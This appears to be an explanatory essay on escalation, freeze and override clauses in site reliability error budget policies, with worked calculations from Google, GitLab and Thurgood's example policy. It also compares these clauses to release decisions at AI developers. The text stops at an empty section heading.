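# Escalation and override clauses in error budget policies, and how they fit AI developers

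## Error budgets and the people who decide on releases

An error budget policy is a written agreement about when a software team must stop changing a service that has been failing too often. It comes from site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's practice of having software engineers run services to agreed reliability targets. SRE also refers to the team that does this work. The people who sign the policy agree in advance how much failure to accept, what to do once the service has used up that allowance, which changes may still be released, and who decides if they disagree.

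Companies that develop advanced AI models face a similar decision. One group wants to release a model, another thinks it is not yet safe enough, and someone has the authority to choose between them. The largest developers publish safety frameworks that state which model capabilities require which safeguards and who decides. Whether the clauses of an error budget policy would work in such a framework depends partly on how the budget is calculated and partly on who holds which powers.

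### Measuring how much failure is left

Google's *Implementing SLOs* starts with a service level indicator (SLI), the number of good events divided by the total number of events. A good event might be a web request that succeeds, or one that is answered within 100 milliseconds. The service level objective (SLO) is the internal target for that indicator over a set period. The error budget is one minus the SLO, the share of events that can fail before the team misses its target.

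Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, does the sum for a fictional mobile game that receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks and has an SLO of 99.9%:

error budget = 1 − 0.999 = 0.001

allowed errors = 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

If 400 requests have failed so far in the period, the team has 600 failures left. How it gets the 400 back depends on the window. Google recommends a rolling four-week window because users do not forget an outage when a new month begins, and because a whole number of weeks always contains the same number of weekends. Under a rolling window, the budget recovers gradually as each failure drops out of the count after 28 days. In Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, the budget is usually monthly and resets when the month ends, so a team that has exceeded its budget on the 30th may be free to release again on the 1st.

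The burn rate shows how fast the budget is going. It is the observed failure rate divided by the rate that the SLO allows, and Google's *Alerting on SLOs* gives the reference point: at a burn rate of 1, the service has exactly nothing left at the end of the window. With a full budget and a steady rate of failure, the time to exhaustion is the length of the window divided by the burn rate. For Thurgood's game, with traffic spread evenly at about 35,700 requests a day, this gives:

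| Burn rate | Share of requests failing | Errors per day | Budget lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | about 36 | 28 days |
| 2 | 0.2% | about 71 | 14 days |
| 10 | 1% | about 357 | 2.8 days |
| 1,000 | 100% | about 35,700 | 40 minutes |

Engineers use the burn rate to decide how urgently to respond. Google suggests paging someone immediately if a service uses 2% of its 30-day error budget in an hour, which is a burn rate of 14.4. For a burn rate of 1 that lasts three days, Google suggests only a ticket, which engineers can handle during working hours.

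Error budgets allow some failure because users reach a service through laptops, home networks and internet providers that fail more often than the service does, and most users cannot tell 99.999% availability from 100%. A team that promised 100% could also never change anything. The *Introduction* to O'Reilly's book *Site Reliability Engineering*, written by the Google vice president who founded the SRE team, makes exceptions for pacemakers and anti-lock brakes but otherwise treats the right level of availability as a product question that depends on what users will accept.

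The method has two weaknesses that matter for AI. First, it needs a lot of events. Google calculates that a service with ten requests an hour and a 99.9% target loses 13.9% of its 30-day budget to a single failure, and a number that jumps that much is a poor guide. Second, it counts every failure alike, though even ordinary software has failures that nobody would manage by budget. Google's *Embracing Risk* compares two faults in an app that stores contacts. One stops profile pictures from loading, and the other shows a user's private contacts to a stranger. Both could produce the same number of errors, but Google would consider it appropriate to take the whole service down only for the second.

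### The conflict over releases

Before site reliability engineering (SRE), companies usually had one group write software and another keep it running. The developers wanted to launch features, while the operators, who would be woken at night if something broke, wanted the system left alone. Roth (2015), in *(Un)Reliability Budgets*, an early account of error budgets by a Google reliability engineer, traces the conflict to companies judging developers by how quickly they ship and SREs by whether the service stays up. Each side also lacks information the other has. Developers know how much work a release took, and SREs know how the service is behaving.

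The operators' suspicion of change has some basis. Thurgood attributes roughly 70% of Google's outages to changes. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis*, which draws on thousands of incident reviews between 2010 and 2017, gives a similar figure, with new program code triggering 37% of outages and new configuration another 31%. Hardware accounted for 2%. These shares do not show how risky a single release is, because Google does not give the number of releases that went out without trouble.

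An example in Google's workbook shows how an error budget lets a company compare different kinds of failure. A service with a 97% target is allowed 109,897 errors in four weeks. A faulty release that runs for four hours causes 14,066 errors, about 13% of the budget, while a database failure causes 72,000, or 65%. But the company has had only one database failure in five years and has two or three bad releases every year, so over time the releases use about twice as much of the budget. Teams that disagree about whose problem deserves the engineers' time can settle the argument by comparing these figures.

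Without an agreed number, operators and developers fall back on procedure. Operators add launch reviews with a check for every past outage. According to the account that O'Reilly published, developers respond with fewer "launches" and more "flag flips" or "incremental updates", which do not need a review. A flag flip turns on code that is already installed, and users may not notice any difference from a launch. Any rule about releases gives the people it restricts a reason to call a release something else.

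With an error budget, developers and SREs argue about the target once, in advance, instead of arguing about each release. The monitoring system tracks how much budget is left, and developers may release as long as some remains. When little is left, Roth expects the developers themselves to ask for more testing, because they do not want to lose their next launch. SREs no longer have to give an opinion on every change, because they can point to a number that the developers accepted. Roth offers this as Google's experience and does not compare release speed or outages before and after, so the account explains how the budget is supposed to work but is weaker evidence of how well it works.

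Google acknowledges that error budgets work only if the SRE team has the authority to stop launches. The founder of SRE doubts that developers would accept a halt for the rest of a quarter unless their own managers ordered it.

### Who takes part

On the software side, the product manager decides what the product should be and normally owns the SLO, though in a small company the chief technology officer (CTO) may own it. By agreeing to the target, the product manager accepts that anything worse is bad enough to justify engineering time. The development team writes the software and agrees to reduce the risk to users once the budget is used up. The SRE team runs the service and agrees that it can meet the target without exhausting itself. If any of the three will not enforce the policy, Google advises changing the indicator or the target until all of them will.

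The executive sponsor ranks above them. *Ownership, Governance, and Review Cycles*, a guide from the SLO software vendor Nobl9, gives this role to a vice president of engineering, a CTO or someone similarly senior, who supplies authority and resources and resolves conflicts between teams.

Companies divide this work differently. GitLab runs a platform on which other companies build software, and its target of 99.95% allows about 20 minutes of failure in 28 days. Under GitLab's *Engineering Error Budgets*, the infrastructure department sets the target and product management is responsible for meeting it, whereas at Google product management defines the SLO. Whoever sets the target also determines how often releases will stop. Google's engineers say that a team whose error budget is too small for its launches may choose to loosen its SLO.

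At an AI developer, the product lead wants to release the model to customers. The safety team tests what the model can do, such as whether it can help someone write malware, and checks whether the safeguards work. Some developers also have an advisory group, such as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, that reads the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or another senior leader can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee may oversee that decision.

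European rules point towards a similar ladder. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, as its chairs explain on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and its safety and security chapter gives developers of the most advanced models one way to meet their duties under the AI Act. According to ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers*, a developer that follows the code must assign responsibility for risk at five levels. The first is the board in its supervisory function, or another independent body such as a council, and the second is the executive management.

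The safety team is the closest counterpart to the SRE team, but only loosely. SREs operate the service, feel the effects of a bad release themselves, and can point to a count of errors. A safety team can count some things, such as how often a filter misses a harmful request, but much of its case rests on a judgement about harm that has not happened yet. California's law on frontier AI, which Counsel Stack reproduces, defines "critical safety incidents" that include loss of control of a model causing death or bodily injury. No one could sensibly allow a certain number of such incidents every four weeks, so for the worst outcomes an AI developer is closer to a maker of pacemakers than to a maker of mobile games.

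### What counts as a release

Thurgood's policy applies to the game's server code, which goes out daily, and to the app on users' phones, which goes out weekly. Data changes count as releases too. More kinds of change count as releases for an AI model.

The clearest case of a release is a new set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. But a developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing the weights. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's first message, which alters every new conversation at once. It can change the safeguards, for instance by making a filter less strict, so that users can get answers the same model previously withheld. It can widen access by opening a model to the public when only selected testers could use it before, or by connecting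 it to new tools. And it can use the model inside the company to write code or run experiments, months before any customer sees it.

A changed prompt or filter resembles a configuration change in ordinary software. Google's figures on outages don't cover AI models, but they show that configuration changes triggered almost as many outages as new code did. A policy that covered only new code would have missed nearly a third of the outages. A rule that covers only new weights could similarly miss failures caused by changed prompts or filters.

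California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), treats these cases unevenly. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. In the wording given by Counsel Stack, to "deploy" a model means to make it available to a third party, except when this is mainly for development or evaluation. Use by the developer's own staff is therefore not deployment, but the framework that a large developer publishes must also cover the decision to use a model extensively inside the company.

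The developer decides, at least at first, when a modification is substantial. According to the National Law Review, its framework must describe how it determines that a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. A company that wanted to avoid a report would be tempted in the same way as the developers with their flag flips, but it would have to put its criterion in writing first.

### Stopping, exempting, overruling and reverting

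Authority over a release consists of four powers, and the same person need not hold them all.

In an error budget policy, the power to stop a change from going out is a freeze, a halt on new releases that begins when the budget runs out, so nobody has to persuade anyone to stop releases at that point. At an AI developer, somebody normally has to decide to withhold the model. The power to stop may also apply to a training run, which has no users.

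Exempting means excluding a kind of change, or a cause of failure, from the freeze. Policy writers choose the exemptions, usually for urgent security fixes, before anyone knows which release will benefit. A broad enough list of exemptions would prevent the freeze from stopping any releases.

An override lets one particular release go ahead despite a freeze or an adverse safety recommendation. It differs from an exemption because a named person makes the decision after looking at the specific case, and can be asked about it later. Such cases usually reach that person through escalation, which means passing a dispute to someone with more authority. A careful policy does not let an executive ignore figures that everyone accepts just because that executive can settle disagreements about the figures.

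Reverting replaces what is already in use with an earlier version, whereas a freeze leaves the faulty release running. When the faulty release ran for four hours, reverting it after the first hour would have prevented nearly all of the later errors, while a freeze would have prevented none. Google tells engineers to "roll back first and diagnose afterward". It prefers that a reliable monitoring system watch the rollout, with the engineer in charge of the rollout as the fallback. There is no time to escalate the decision, because at a burn rate of 1,000 the game's budget would be gone in 40 minutes, possibly before the CTO had joined the call.

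## When releases stop and what may still ship

Under Thurgood's policy for the mobile game, the team halts all changes and releases, apart from security fixes and P0 issues, if the game has exceeded its error budget over the preceding four weeks. The freeze lasts until the game is back within its SLO. A P0 is a bug of the highest priority, and everyone drops other work to fix it. With a budget of 1,000 errors, the 1,001st error in any four-week period starts the freeze, which ends when enough old errors have dropped out of the window.

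Security fixes are usually easy to recognise, but Thurgood's policy does not specify who assigns the P0 label. Google's older rule, in *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, allows a team to ship urgent security fixes and fixes for whatever is causing the extra errors. If a minor bug has made a few of the game's requests fail each day for weeks, the team can ship the repair as soon as it is ready under the older rule, but under Thurgood's policy someone must first declare the bug a P0.

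If a single incident uses more than 20% of the four-week budget (200 errors for the game), the policy requires the team to write a postmortem, a review of what went wrong. The postmortem must include at least one P0 task that addresses the root cause, and the freeze should not delay that task. The 20% rule applies even when plenty of budget is left, so an incident with 250 errors in an otherwise quiet month requires a postmortem but does not stop releases.

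A second 20% rule covers recurring failures. If one class of outage uses more than 20% of the budget over a quarter, the team must put a P0 item in its plan for the next quarter. Suppose the game has six incidents in four weeks with 190 errors each. Their total of 1,140 errors exceeds the four-week budget and starts a freeze, but no single incident is large enough to require a postmortem. If all six are of one class, they also trigger the quarterly rule, because a 13-week quarter has a budget of 3,250 errors and 20% of that is 650.

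### What the team works on during a freeze

Thurgood also lists causes of failure that affect only what the engineers work on and do not exempt the team from the freeze. The team must work on reliability if its own bug or procedural error used up the budget, if the monitoring system missed errors that would have taken the game over its limit, or if a postmortem shows a way to soften a hard dependency. A hard dependency is a component without which the game fails completely, and softening it means the game can keep running, perhaps with fewer features, when the component is down.

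The developers may keep working on features if the errors came from a company-wide network problem, or from another team's service and that team has frozen its own releases to fix it. They may also continue if the errors came from traffic outside the SLO, such as load tests, or if the system counted errors that no user noticed.

Read literally, the policy still stops the game's releases after a company-wide network failure, though the developers can keep writing new features. A load test that produces 2,000 errors also stops releases until someone corrects the count, and the CTO settles any disagreement between the teams about the count. If the monitoring system missed errors, the team must work on reliability even though the recorded total is low enough for releases to continue.

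Thurgood says that the policy is not a punishment, though a freeze may seem unfair to developers who did nothing wrong. Users don't care which team was responsible, and Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018) argue in *Understanding error budget overspend* for a freeze whatever the cause, because an exhausted budget means that users have suffered too much and need a break.

It is harder to decide how long a freeze should last. Hilton, Warner and Bramley (2018), in *Good housekeeping for error budgets*, describe a service that is 20 minutes over its budget under a rolling 30-day window. If 15 of those minutes fall on the oldest day in the window and five on the day after, the service is back within its budget in two days. In practice, they would wait until 20% of the budget was available, so that a small fault did not start another freeze. But if one bad day uses the whole month's budget, the freeze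 lasts a month, which they concede may not be acceptable.

### The Play team's four thresholds

In January 2018 Google published a policy that avoids most of these month-long freezes. Alex Bramley, one of the two engineers who wrote the post, told the podcast Conversations about Software Engineering that it is a lightly edited version of what his team did for Google Play, the company's app store. The Japanese edition of the posts, Google Cloud's *エラー バジェットの使い過ぎが意味するもの* (2018), gives the conditions in full:

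| Threshold | Condition | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | An alert shows that the SLO is at risk | The SRE on call investigates, redirects traffic or rolls back a release, and informs the developers, who need not do anything yet |
| 2 | The SREs conclude that they need help, and both teams agree that the SLO reflects what users should get | The engineers on call in both teams give priority to fixing the cause |
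| 3 | At least a week has passed at threshold 2, the service is not "back in SLO", and the 30-day budget is gone | The SREs stop feature releases and ship only carefully checked fixes for bugs whose cause they know |
| 4 | At least a week has passed at threshold 3, the service is still not "back in SLO", and either the 90-day budget is gone or the developers refuse to pause feature work | The SREs ask executives for more engineers, or stop supporting the service |

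The first threshold comes well before the budget runs out. An SRE gets a page if the service uses nine hours' worth of budget in one hour, and a ticket if it uses a week's worth in a week.

At the second threshold, the teams can decide that the target is wrong. Hilton and colleagues describe a service with an allowance of 43 minutes a month that regularly uses 50 to 60. If the company finds that exceeding the allowance by half costs only 1% of revenue, it may prefer to lower the target from 99.9% to 99.5%, which allows 216 minutes. Hilton and colleagues want the company to record the data behind such a change, because otherwise a team could raise its allowance whenever it went over.

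The third threshold depends on what "back in SLO" means. According to Google Cloud, engineers can bring a service back in SLO by finding the root cause and fixing the whole class of problem, or by automating the remedy so that nobody has to intervene. If the problem is very unlikely to threaten the SLO again, they can wait a week instead. Suppose a flag flip causes an outage. Turning the flag off ends the outage but does not bring the service back in SLO, because that status has little to do with the current error rate. The engineers also have to make the next bad flag less dangerous, for instance by rolling flags out in stages or reverting them automatically when errors rise.

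### The same outage with and without a freeze

Tipton and Bramley (2018), in *Applying the Escalation Policy*, try out the thresholds on a service with an SLO of 99.9%. The service normally fails 0.05% of requests, so ordinary errors use half the budget. In their first scenario, another team releases a faulty version of a component that the service depends on, and half of all requests fail for an hour until that team rolls it back. With even traffic, the outage uses about 70% of the 30-day budget:

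allowed outage = 0.001 × 30 × 24 hours = 0.72 hours

this outage = 0.5 × 1 hour = 0.5 hours

share of budget = 0.5 ÷ 0.72 = 69%

The month's ordinary errors use another 50% of the budget, bringing the total to about 119%. The SREs still don't have to stop releases. If they judge that such a fault is rare enough, or that the other team has dealt with it, the service counts as back in SLO and they don't escalate past the first threshold. Tipton and Bramley say this is deliberate, because the policy "errs on the side of development velocity". If the same outage happened again a week later, the two outages and the ordinary errors would together use about 96% of a 90-day budget, and the SREs would move to the second or third threshold.

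Under Thurgood's policy, the same outage would start a freeze at once. The game handles about 1,490 requests an hour, so it would lose about 745. Adding the 500 ordinary errors brings the total to roughly 1,245. New ordinary errors would replace old ones as fast as those dropped out of the window, so the total would stay above 1,000 until the outage was four weeks old, even if the other team had repaired its component on the first day.

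Tipton and Bramley then consider the same outage, except that nobody can find the cause. The SREs quickly bring in the developers, and the engineers on call in both teams spend the next week investigating. If they still have no explanation, the SREs stop feature releases until the outage leaves the 30-day window, about three weeks later. Users have had the same number of errors as in the first scenario, but no one knows whether the outage will happen again.

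Tipton and Bramley summarize the third threshold as an exhausted 30-day budget with an unknown cause. The full policy is stricter, because a team that has found the cause but not fixed it is still out of SLO, so the freeze continues. Under the shorter version, developers could end a freeze by giving a convincing diagnosis without fixing the problem.

### A slow regression and the date of the freeze

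Another scenario starts with a bug that nobody notices at first. A release raises the failure rate from 0.05% to 0.15%, a burn rate of 1.5, and for weeks neither the SREs nor the developers can work out why. An SRE gets a ticket after about five days, and the SREs bring in the developers after seven. The two teams suspect a performance problem because the processors are busier, but the optimisations that reach users on day 16 do not help. By then the developers have released new code every day for two weeks, and it is no longer practical to roll it all back.

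On day 20 the 30-day budget runs out and the SREs stop releases. Two developers and an SRE make the fault their priority and ship their fixes as a weekly patch to the version already in use. On day 60 the 90-day budget runs out, and the SREs ask executives for more developer time. A deeper investigation then turns up problems in the architecture, and the developers rewrite some features to remove a rare interaction between the server and the client.

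Dividing each budget by the new failure rate gives the two dates:

30 days × 0.1% ÷ 0.15% = 20 days

90 days × 0.1% ÷ 0.15% = 60 days

This sum counts errors only from the day of the regression, as if the service had started that day with a full budget. But it had been failing 0.05% of requests all along. Under a sliding window, the last 30 days include *t* days at the new rate and 30 − *t* days at the old one, and the budget runs out when their errors add up to the allowance:

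0.15*t* + 0.05 × (30 − *t*) = 0.1 × 30

0.1*t* = 1.5

*t* = 15

The same calculation for 90 days gives 45. For the weekly budget, which triggers the ticket, it gives three and a half days:

| Budget | Result when it runs out | Counting from the regression | Sliding window with ordinary errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 days | Ticket to an SRE | Day 4.7 | Day 3.5 |
| 30 days | SREs may stop releases | Day 20 | Day 15 |
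| 90 days | SREs may go to executives | Day 60 | Day 45 |

Tipton and Bramley are inconsistent about this. They do include ordinary errors in the one-hour outage scenario, and without those errors the service would have used only 70% of its 30-day budget.

The five-day difference would have mattered to the developers. With a sliding window, the SREs could have stopped releases on day 15, the day before the optimisations went out. The required week at the second threshold began on day 7, so it would already have passed. The optimisations were based on a wrong guess about the cause, so they might not have qualified as fixes for a known bug.

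With a budget that resets, as under Google's older rule, the time it takes for releases to stop depends on when in the period the regression arrives. If it arrives at the start of a 30-day period, releases stop after 20 days and resume ten days later, when the budget resets, even though nobody has fixed anything. If it arrives 16 days in, the budget just lasts until the reset, and releases don't stop until day 20 of the next period, 34 days after the regression. Google Cloud avoids this by recommending a shorter window for freezes than for quarterly reports. For example, it suggests a freeze when a service has used a third of its quarterly budget in the past 30 days. That is about one month's budget, so the trigger is nearly the same as the Play team's third threshold, but without the extra conditions.

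The method of counting also affects how a freeze ends. Suppose the engineers repair the regression on day 60 and the failure rate returns to 0.05%. Under Thurgood's four-week window, the total takes another 14 days to fall to the limit. The Play team's SREs can consider lifting the freeze as soon as they have found and fixed the cause. Google Cloud calls this borrowing from the future error budget. Lifting the freeze early is fairly safe here, because ordinary errors use only half of what the SLO allows. If the normal failure rate were 0.09%, the recovery would take 23 days instead of 14, and any new fault would push the service over its limit again. Google Cloud says that SREs may refuse to lift a freeze early in such a case.

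### Why one team uses a rule and the other uses judgement

Thurgood's freeze depends on how many errors users have already had. The Play team's SREs also consider whether the same failure is likely to return. Both are good reasons to stop releases, and a team's preference seems to depend mostly on how much a delay would hurt it. According to Google Cloud, the Play team works in a fast and very competitive market, where new features matter more than the last fraction of availability. Bramley adds that most people open the app store on a phone over a wireless connection and expect occasional failures. Google Cloud admits that the policy would be a poor model for a service with a target of 99.99% or higher.

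Judgement also suits a team that learns from its outages. If engineers fix the cause of each outage, the next will probably have a different cause, and a fixed response will often be wrong. But Google Cloud warns that if responses vary too much, some people will try to get a lenient one and developers will stop trusting the process. The thresholds are meant to narrow the range of responses, so the Play team's policy combines rules and judgement.

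Bramley says small overruns cause more argument than major outages, which explains the mixture. After a total outage of four hours, he says, anyone who insisted on shipping a feature would "get laughed out of the room". The postmortem produces a list of repairs, and other work can resume once the engineers have finished them. But when a service fails 0.11% of requests instead of 0.1%, every developer can reasonably claim that such a small excess should not delay a feature. Bramley wants the policy enforced without discussion in these cases. If both teams have known about the problem for more than a week and the budget for the whole period is gone, feature releases stop.

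In principle, the SREs could still give in to pressure by declaring a problem solved too early, and the developers have an incentive to encourage this. Thurgood's rule leaves less to argue about, since the developers would have to dispute the count itself. A company that does not trust its engineers to resist pressure may be better off with a freeze that is sometimes too long than with one that starts only when somebody insists on it.

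Google Cloud gives three reasons why stopping feature releases helps. Releases normally use more of the budget than anything else, so the service recovers faster without them. New code could also bring new bugs while engineers are still looking for the old one. And developers who cannot ship have a reason to help with the repair. Bramley says that in practice an SRE manager asks the development manager for a couple of engineers and usually gets them, because their work will unblock everyone else's.

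A freeze can also do harm. If developers keep writing features during it, the changes pile up and reach users all at once. Hilton and colleagues expect unusually many failures in the week after a freeze over Black Friday or New Year. They treat a freeze as a last resort and suggest other measures first. A team that normally spends 5% of its time on reliability could raise that to 50% while the service is missing its SLO. It could also pay for spare capacity, or appoint someone to study the failures and recommend repairs, if the company has promised in advance to prioritize those repairs.

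### GitLab's policy without a freeze

Bramley calls the practice of blocking features "pretty controversial outside of Google". *Issue #107* of the newsletter SRE Weekly described a Google SRE escalation policy as "almost punitive in nature", though Google's engineers insist that a freeze is not a punishment.

As of June 2026, GitLab's error budget policy does not stop releases. A team that exceeds its budget of 20 minutes in 28 days must commit to improving reliability, and feature development becomes "secondary". Hilton and colleagues suggest a similar change in how a team spends its time as an alternative to a freeze. If a part of the product is over budget for three consecutive months, it goes on the agenda of a management meeting, and the team responsible may face further restrictions on feature development.

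| Policy | Trigger | What stops | Who acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thurgood's example | More errors in four weeks than the budget allows | All changes except P0 issues and security fixes | The team, automatically |
| Google's older rule | The budget for the month is gone | All changes except urgent security fixes and fixes for the cause of the errors | The team, automatically |
| Play team, according to Google Cloud | The 30-day budget is gone and the service is not "back in SLO" after at least a week at threshold 2 | Feature releases | The SREs |
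| GitLab | More than 20 minutes of failure in 28 days | No releases; features take second place | The product team, with possible restrictions after three months |

GitLab's target is stricter than the Play team's, but missing it has milder consequences. A 50% outage for an hour counts as 30 minutes of failure, so it would exceed GitLab's budget by half. A steady failure rate of 0.15% would use about 60 minutes every four weeks, three times the budget. On the Play team, such a regression leads to a freeze within three weeks and reaches executives within about two months. At GitLab, it could continue for three months, with releases still going out, before anyone considered restrictions.

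GitLab also treats failures outside a team's control differently. Thurgood's list of causes affects only what the developers work on, whereas a correction at GitLab changes a team's total. GitLab's policy does not automatically exclude an outage of a shared database from each team's total. GitLab expects short outages to make little difference over 28 days, but the teams can discuss a manual correction if the effect is large. When more than five teams are over budget in the same month, infrastructure engineers look for a common cause before they publish the figures.

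A team at GitLab can also get a temporary exception if senior managers from both product and infrastructure approve it. One such exception gave a team a target of 99.79%, with a review due on 30 April 2026, so that the team could concentrate on long-term work to help the platform grow. That target allows about 85 minutes of failure in 28 days, more than four times the normal budget.

In *Implementing SLOs*, Google warns that an SLO becomes just another performance indicator unless the organisation commits to using the error budget for decisions. GitLab has made such a commitment, but it concerns how teams divide their time, so an SRE there who thinks the next release is too risky cannot cite an exhausted budget as a reason to stop it.

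## Who may lift a freeze and who settles disputes

Thurgood's policy exempts security fixes and P0 issues from a freeze, but it has no clause for granting an exception to a particular launch. A product manager will eventually want to launch something after the error budget is spent, perhaps because a partner has already advertised the date. If the policy gives her no way to request an exception, she can call the launch a P0 or try to convince the CTO that the error count is wrong. If either tactic works, other teams will copy it.

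### Silver bullets

A "silver bullet" is a token that lets a stakeholder propose ignoring a freeze, according to *GCP DevOps Certification*, Heggs's notes from studying for a Google Cloud certificate. A team gives these tokens to its stakeholders. If a stakeholder still wants a release to go ahead during a freeze, she hands a token to the SREs, who let the release through. Used tokens are not replaced.

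Heggs does not specify how many tokens a team should hand out, how senior the holders should be or what happens after someone uses one, so a company would have to write most of the clause itself. It would also have to decide whether the SREs can refuse a token. Heggs writes that the holder may "propose" ignoring the rules, which suggests that the SREs can refuse, but also that handing over the token enables the release, which suggests that they can't.

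Scarcity makes the holder compare today's launch with later ones. Suppose the product manager expects three freezes in the coming year. Each will block one launch, and the cost of waiting is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100,000. With a token for every freeze, she would use one each time. With one token for all three, she has to work backwards from the last freeze:

third freeze: use the token on any launch; average saving = $50,000

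second freeze: use it if waiting costs more than $50,000; average saving = ½ × $75,000 + ½ × $50,000 = $62,500

first freeze: use it if waiting costs more than $62,500

| Tokens for three freezes | Cost of waiting that justifies using one at the first freeze |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | more than $62,500 |
| 2 | more than $37,500 |
| 3 | any cost |

A company can make the holder of override tokens more selective by issuing fewer of them, and nobody has to judge whether a launch is important. But the holder has less reason to save tokens as the year goes on, and at the last freeze will use a leftover one on anything. A company that issues new tokens every January should therefore expect some trivial overrides in December, unless it lets people keep unused tokens.

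A failed launch can also extend the freeze. Suppose an outage has put the mobile game into a four-week freeze and the product manager uses her token on day 20. If the launch makes half of all requests fail for an hour, it adds about 745 errors. With the usual 500 or so, that keeps the game over its limit of 1,000 until day 48. Releasing one feature eight days early therefore risks extending the freeze by 20 days, which would delay everyone else's launches too.

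A token does not make its holder think about the risk to users, however, because a launch with a 50% chance of failing uses one token, the same as a launch with a 1% chance. A named approver has to justify the risk, because colleagues will know whom to ask if the launch fails. A product manager gains from the launch, so a company that gives her the tokens is relying mostly on their scarcity to limit risky launches. If a vice president of engineering is the approver, she first has to explain the launch to someone who also answers for outages.

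A written record keeps the approver accountable for longer. Google asks teams to write down the reasons for their SLOs, even when the numbers are guesses, so that later engineers don't trust the numbers too much. A company could record each override in the same way, noting the state of the budget, the expected benefit and the result. The approver then couldn't change the justification after an outage, and whoever reviews the policy could see whether exceptions had become routine. Thurgood's policy, for example, is due for review just under a year after its approval. But a company with few tokens will have few overrides to learn from, so the record would be a poor guide to whether they are safe. If one launch in ten fails, there is a 73% chance that three overrides will all succeed.

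### Writing off the debt or moving the target

A company can also end a freeze without granting an exception to anyone. Rensin, in *Learn How to Apply SRE Outside of Engineering with Dave Rensin*, a 2019 conference talk, treats an overspent budget as a debt. Rensin was then a senior director of engineering at Google. A service with a target of 99.99% may fail for 4.32 minutes in 30 days, so an outage of nine minutes uses about two months' budget, and the simplest response is to freeze new releases for 30 days. Someone in the audience asked about a Google Cloud outage that summer which, by his estimate, had used 50 times the budget. At Rensin's rate of repayment, the freeze would last about four years:

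overspend = 50 − 1 = 49 monthly budgets

freeze = 49 × 30 days = 1,470 days

Rensin answered that Google declares "bankruptcy" in such cases. It accepts that it will never make up for the errors, but it has to respond seriously in some other way. Engineers ask why the outage lasted so long, for instance whether nobody noticed it, they could not roll back, or the teams involved did not talk to each other. Rensin did not say who at Google may declare bankruptcy, though whoever can do so can lift a freeze.

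Thurgood's policy does not need a bankruptcy clause, because every error leaves the count after four weeks. Its weakness is that an outage using 50 times the budget leads to the same four-week freeze as one that barely exceeds it, so any difference in response has to come from the postmortem.

A team can end a freeze less visibly by changing its SLO. Google lets a team keep an "aspirational" SLO, a stricter target that the team measures but that the error budget policy explicitly exempts from any action, so that the team can work towards a better service without being in a permanent state of emergency. But a team in a freeze could call its current target aspirational and adopt a looser one, which would end the freeze that day without anyone using a token.

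Sometimes the looser target is correct. Google advises loosening the SLO if a service misses it and customers are satisfied anyway, and fixing the product if they are not. Rensin also wants users' reactions to determine the target. He accepts that a company may be unable to afford the reliability its users want, but says it should then keep the target where users need it and admit the gap, because lowering the target to what it can afford only hides the problem.

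### Disputes about the count, the rule and the case

Under Thurgood's policy, the CTO settles disagreements about "the calculation of the error budget or the specific actions it defines". The clause does not clearly cover other kinds of dispute.

People who dispute the calculation often disagree about what counts as a failure. Suppose a release breaks a link in the game's app, and players make 300 requests for a page that doesn't exist. The server answers each request with a 404, the code for "not found". In Datadog's *Solving reliability fears with service level objectives (Google)* (2018), a recorded talk, two Google engineers explain that a 404 usually counts as a success, because the server has answered a mistyped address correctly. If the game has had 900 other errors, the total is 900 without the 404s and 1,200 with them, and only the higher total starts a freeze.

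The two engineers recommend writing each indicator down twice, as a specification and as an implementation. The specification, such as "the profile page should load successfully", states in plain words what the team wants to know. The implementation states which codes count and where the system measures them. By comparing the two, the CTO can see that the 300 requests passed the implementation but failed the specification, and so should count.

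Outside evidence also helps. Google compared the number of support tickets with the budget lost each day. On one day, customers sent 40 tickets but the service lost no budget, which suggests that the monitoring system missed something. In *SLO Adoption and Usage in Site Reliability Engineering*, a report by Google and O'Reilly, McCoy and Forsgren (2020) point out that an application's server often reports whether its own responses were good, which creates a conflict of interest, and that it may fail to detect bad ones.

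Teams also argue about whose budget a shared failure should count against. Rensin says it should count against everyone's, because users do not care which layer broke. He describes a firmware bug in a power controller that Google had bought from a supplier. The bug threatened power in three data centres at once, and every team that ran services there had its share of the errors counted against its budget. Teams that could quickly move their traffic elsewhere lost very little. Rensin says he has never seen a case where the dependent team could do nothing to limit the damage. This rule may be hard on a small team, but it leaves less for a CTO to decide than GitLab's system of discussing corrections afterwards.

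Even after the parties accept the count, they may disagree about what the policy requires. For example, the developers may have a patch that fixes the cause of an outage but also contains a new game mode, because the two share code. The SREs want only the fix, but the developers say separating the two would take a week. The CTO can settle this under Thurgood's clause, but the clause sets no deadline and leaves open whether the patch may go out in the meantime. The game's server code ships every day, so if the CTO takes five days to reply, either five releases go out during a freeze or releases are delayed for five days, possibly needlessly. Keeping the freeze in force until the CTO decides would at least give the developers a reason to raise the matter quickly.

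The hardest case arises when everyone agrees on the count and on what the rule means, but the product manager still thinks a freeze would be a mistake this time. Google's workbook says a policy should include an escalation path for disagreements over whether the agreed actions are "appropriate in the circumstances". The same chapter also says that stakeholders who cannot agree that the policy should apply must return to the stage at which they approved it.

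With an escalation path, a senior executive can make an exception without changing the rule. If the stakeholders return to the approval stage, they may change the rule for every future case, but only with the SREs' consent. The SREs can therefore block a change they oppose, but the developers' consent is needed as well. If the freeze lapses while the parties renegotiate, a development team can suspend it by withdrawing its agreement, and the policy then binds only people who already want to follow it. Google doesn't specify what happens to the freeze during renegotiation. A company that uses this procedure should state in its policy that the old version stays in force until all three parties have approved a new one.

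### The executive sponsor

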